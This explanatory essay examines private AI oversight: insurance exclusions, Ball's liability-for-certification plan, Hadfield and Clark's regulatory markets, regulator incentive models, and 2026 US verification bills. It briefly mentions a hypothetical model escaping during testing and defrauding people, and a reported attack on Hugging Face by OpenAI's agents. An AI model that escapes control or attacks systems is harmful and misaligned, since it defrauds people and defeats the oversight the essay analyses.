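Streaming services evened out loudness because their listeners disliked adjusting the volume, and doing so cost almost nothing. AI intermediaries may instead benefit from a race. Cloud companies rent out more chips when developers race to train larger models, and a leaderboard draws more visitors when the lead keeps changing. An intermediary that profits from a race needs some other reason to restrain it, and most of the likely reasons apply only to some kinds of harm.

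### Users, buyers and courts

Users press intermediaries to fix failures that affect users, but they also complain when their requests are refused, so their pressure can weaken safeguards that protect other people.

Concern for reputation can make intermediaries act on more kinds of harm, because a scandal can involve harm to people who aren't customers. Apple removed nudify apps mostly after researchers, reporters or officials drew attention to them. But a skipped safety test rarely becomes a scandal until something goes wrong. Concern for reputation may be more effective at getting developers to join a certification scheme. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers need a good reputation to sell AI to large companies, especially in regulated industries. An official certificate might therefore matter far more to them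 than an ordinary fine.

Large buyers can write their concerns into contracts. If a bank required its cloud company to offer it only independently tested models, the cloud company would have a commercial reason to check that the testing had been done. The bank would mainly be protecting itself, though. A government department has more reason to consider people outside the contract, but it may not buy enough to change what a developer sells to everyone else.

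Liability can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, since victims can sue a company they have never dealt with. But it may not apply to intermediaries. Ball points out that American law largely protects phone and electricity companies when customers misuse their services. If courts treated cloud companies the same way, the threat of lawsuits would give those companies little reason to police what developers sell.

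Ball thinks developers should also have some protection from claims over users' misuse, because intelligence has so many uses that almost any harm might count as foreseeable. He also doubts that lawsuits would give developers a clear signal. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, very few cases go to trial, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese AI agent Manus used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would be by far the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, even if Anthropic was barely to blame.

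### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a regular bill. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, proposes legally requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital, so they would have reason to inspect developers and charge the careless ones more. In the earlier game, a higher premium raises *c*, the developer's own loss from cutting corners, before anyone gets hurt.

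So far, many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk instead. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurance firm InterWest Insurance Services describes what each one removes from a business's general liability policy:

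| Exclusion | What the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work |

InterWest says that roughly 86% of US property and casualty policies contain some ISO wording, so the exclusions could spread quickly. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers have gone further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if AI is involved. Cyber or technology policies may still cover some AI losses, according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm, and Fenwick says that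 a minority of insurers have begun to include AI explicitly.

If an insurer excludes AI accidents from its coverage, the business using the model bears the loss and may choose its model more carefully. But the insurer then has no more reason than a cloud company to check the model or investigate accidents.

Even a willing insurer would struggle to price a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium for the whole loss would be $10 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the fair premium would be $100 million. No insurer has the claims history to tell these two cases apart. An insurer that underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price, so it may attract the most customers for years before a disaster exposes the mistake.

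Insurers also cap their payouts. If the policy in this example paid at most $1 billion, the fair premium for a 1-in-10,000 risk would be only $100,000. The insurer would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Insurance should therefore discourage frequent, moderate accidents much better than the worst ones.

If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers would in effect control an admission rule, because a developer that none of them would insure could not operate. This rule could keep out careful developers too. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A government that required AI insurance might have to cover the largest losses itself, and would then need its own way of judging developers.

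### Trading oversight for legal protection

Ball would use liability differently, by offering developers protection from it if they accept private oversight. The plan has five main steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private oversight bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to apply to one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
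3. A certified developer gains protection from injury claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses that protection if it breaks the standards, or if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke a body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body, as issuers sometimes chose the most generous rating agency. Ball's main safeguard is that when a private body loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection. A careful developer therefore has reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's carelessness could lead to the loss of that protection.

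Ball admits that this is a crude tool. If most of the leading developers used the same body, the commission would have to expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and might hesitate. It also might not discover that a body was lax until after a disaster. Ball suggests other ways to keep the bodies independent, including making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

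The plan could also leave developers less careful than before. The threat of lawsuits discourages developers from cutting corners, and the plan removes some of that threat in exchange for audits. If the audits are weak, developers benefit and the public is worse off. One of Ball's variations would reduce this danger by limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage. For larger incidents, either a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer would have no special protection. Both versions would preserve more of the incentive to prevent catastrophes, but would also give developers less reason to join.

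Ball's plan leaves developers liable for accidents that don't involve users, such as a model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

The model that inspired Ball's plan would require developers to join. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, license several private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to hire one. They proposed an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

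A private regulator could write rules, inspect developers, fine them, or build software that monitors their systems. Developers could switch regulators to get a cheaper or more efficient service, but every regulator would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence. Regulators would therefore compete on price and convenience, but could not compete by lowering standards as long as the government checked their results. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so developers would not have to deal with a different system in each.

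Self-driving cars suit this arrangement because accidents happen often enough to measure their rate. A government could set a maximum accident rate and suspend any regulator whose clients exceeded it. The arrangement is much harder to apply to catastrophic misuse of AI, because a government can't wait for several disasters, such as engineered pandemics, before judging which regulator is best.

For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group decide whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence that a model doesn't help attackers. The group would keep updating its requirements as experts learned more. This is a sensible start, but the government would be judging the tests with few real outcomes to check them against.

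A numerical target doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. Developers know exactly what they have to achieve, but a 5% failure rate would be far too high for requests for help making a pathogen.

### Keeping private regulators vigilant

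A government could encourage careful work by paying private regulators a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Developers see its decision and then choose whether to be safe. If good tests lead them to be safe, the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it stops investing and developers become unsafe again.

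Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour. The table applies the model's payoffs to one of their examples, in which careful work costs a regulator 1 and the government's payment is 1.2. A careful regulator catches each unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a careless one never does.

| How developers behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Payment unless it misses, careful regulator | Payment unless it misses, careless regulator |
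|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With a bounty, the careless regulator does better in every row. With the other payment, careful work pays in the first row, where it makes the difference between safe and unsafe development. For this to happen, the payment must be greater than

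extra cost of careful work ÷ (1 − *p*²)

where *p* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe developer. In the example, *p* is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If even a careless regulator caught half of unsafe developers, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

The last row shows why regulators can still become careless. If developers are safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator keeps the whole payment and saves the cost of testing. Some regulators in the simulations became complacent, and unsafe development returned. Stricter regulation isn't always better in the model, because very high detection rates or payments can slow developers down when the risk is too low to justify it.

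The scheme also depends on the government finding out what regulators have missed. In the example, if the government discovered only half of the careless regulator's misses, the payment would have to exceed 2, because the careless regulator would keep the money half the time. Bova and colleagues therefore see private regulators as an addition to government monitoring, which would still have to be good enough to catch the regulators' mistakes.

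The penalty in this model is much stronger than in the earlier race model it builds on, where a developer caught cutting corners lost only one round's income. Here, the regulator or the government slows a caught developer, in the example to half the speed of a safe one. This makes the developer less likely to win the final prize, so being caught matters even when the prize is very large.

### Verification laws in 2026

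American legislators have begun to create a role for private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations. The measures so far differ greatly in strength:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026; state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Lets qualified auditors apply for official designation |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed in May 2026; pilot starts on 1 July 2027 | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers |
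| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed in April 2026; report due by 1 November | Orders a study of verification and possible licensing |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026; referred to House committees | Would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers |

The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) and the AI company BABL AI describe Connecticut's pilot. According to LawAI, certification there would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia's study is all that remains of a bill that, according to the industry group Chamber of Progress, would have made verification mandatory. Fathom (2026) reports that the final version passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes these laws, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his plan.

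California's bill also became weaker. The version introduced in 2025 would have shielded certified developers from injury claims, according to The Dispatch. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) has no shield and doesn't require developers to use a verifier. A court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. So developers have neither the reward in Ball's plan nor the obligation in Hadfield and Clark's. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

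California forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on their findings, which deals with the worst feature of the old credit rating contracts. But the developer still chooses the verifier and can hire a more agreeable one next time. Verifiers may also depend on developers for more than fees. The research group METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. McNerney. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but few verifiers could afford such an investigation without the developer's help.

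The FRONTIER Act would have much more force. It would apply its verification rule to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model's development, internal use, or release. Breaking such an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

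This would reach parts of the race that storefronts and benchmark hosts can't. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to target whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, and for skipped safety tests that is the developer. A verifier with access to the developer's records could find out which tests the developer had skipped. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, though developers would still choose them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction, and the bill doesn't appear to have left committee since.

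### When rivals may agree on safety

Intermediaries could act without a new law if they all adopted the same safety condition, so that none lost business to a more lenient rival. Competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not enough to excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument about a race to the bottom.

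The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do:

- A cloud company that sets its own safety condition, without consulting its rivals, is usually on firm ground, unless it uses a dominant position to hurt a competitor.
- Companies can often develop a common safety test together if each remains free to decide how to use the results.
- An agreement by several clouds to refuse service to any developer that fails the test could look like a boycott, especially since some of those clouds sell competing models.
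- An agreement among developers to release models more slowly would be riskier still, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

European law can exempt an agreement that restricts competition no more than necessary, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. That could be hard to show for a safety rule that mainly benefits people who aren't customers.

Ball warns that developers risk breaking competition law even by sharing safety research directly, and proposes that a government or private oversight body handle the exchange. Such a body could pass on a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards without revealing a developer's prices or release dates. SB 813 requires California to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, but doesn't exempt them from competition law.

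Congress could create a narrow antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for joint safety conditions would need tighter limits, because large companies could use it to agree on a standard that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by imposing the condition itself, because companies then wouldn't have to agree with one another.

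### The dispute over private gatekeepers

Supporters of private oversight argue that it can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Ball expects private bodies to know more about developers, make and enforce rules more cheaply, and specialise in particular kinds of AI, such as open-weight models. Competition between them should also stop the rules from becoming steadily more complicated. Hadfield and Clark add that governments aren't good at taking the financial risks needed to invent new testing technology. California's timetable supports the claim that governments move slowly, because the state has until 2028 just to decide who qualifies as a verifier.

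Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that mandatory verification would add complexity without clear evidence that it improves safety. AI verifiers do lack a long track record, but requiring one before anyone could hire them would make it hard for them to build one.

A more basic objection is that private gatekeepers make decisions for the public without answering to it. Hadfield and Clark share this concern about the industry bodies that now write technical standards. Most of the experts on the committees of the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will use its standards, and large companies can more easily pay staff to take part. The public also has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that prevented them from sharing the documents. They would keep private expertise but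 have governments set the goals.

Private oversight can also displace public rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting in frontier AI. It targets laws such as California's SB 53. One national system would be simpler for developers, but if the verifiers were lenient, states would have lost much of their power to correct them.

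Hadfield and Clark's history of steam boilers suggests how to divide decisions between private experts and government. In 1836, the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed on the goal, so engineers could settle the details. By the same reasoning, private experts are well suited to finding out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, while an elected government should decide how much of that risk the public must accept. The FRONTIER Act would combine these decisions by having verifiers assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A company hired by the developer would then be making a largely political judgment.
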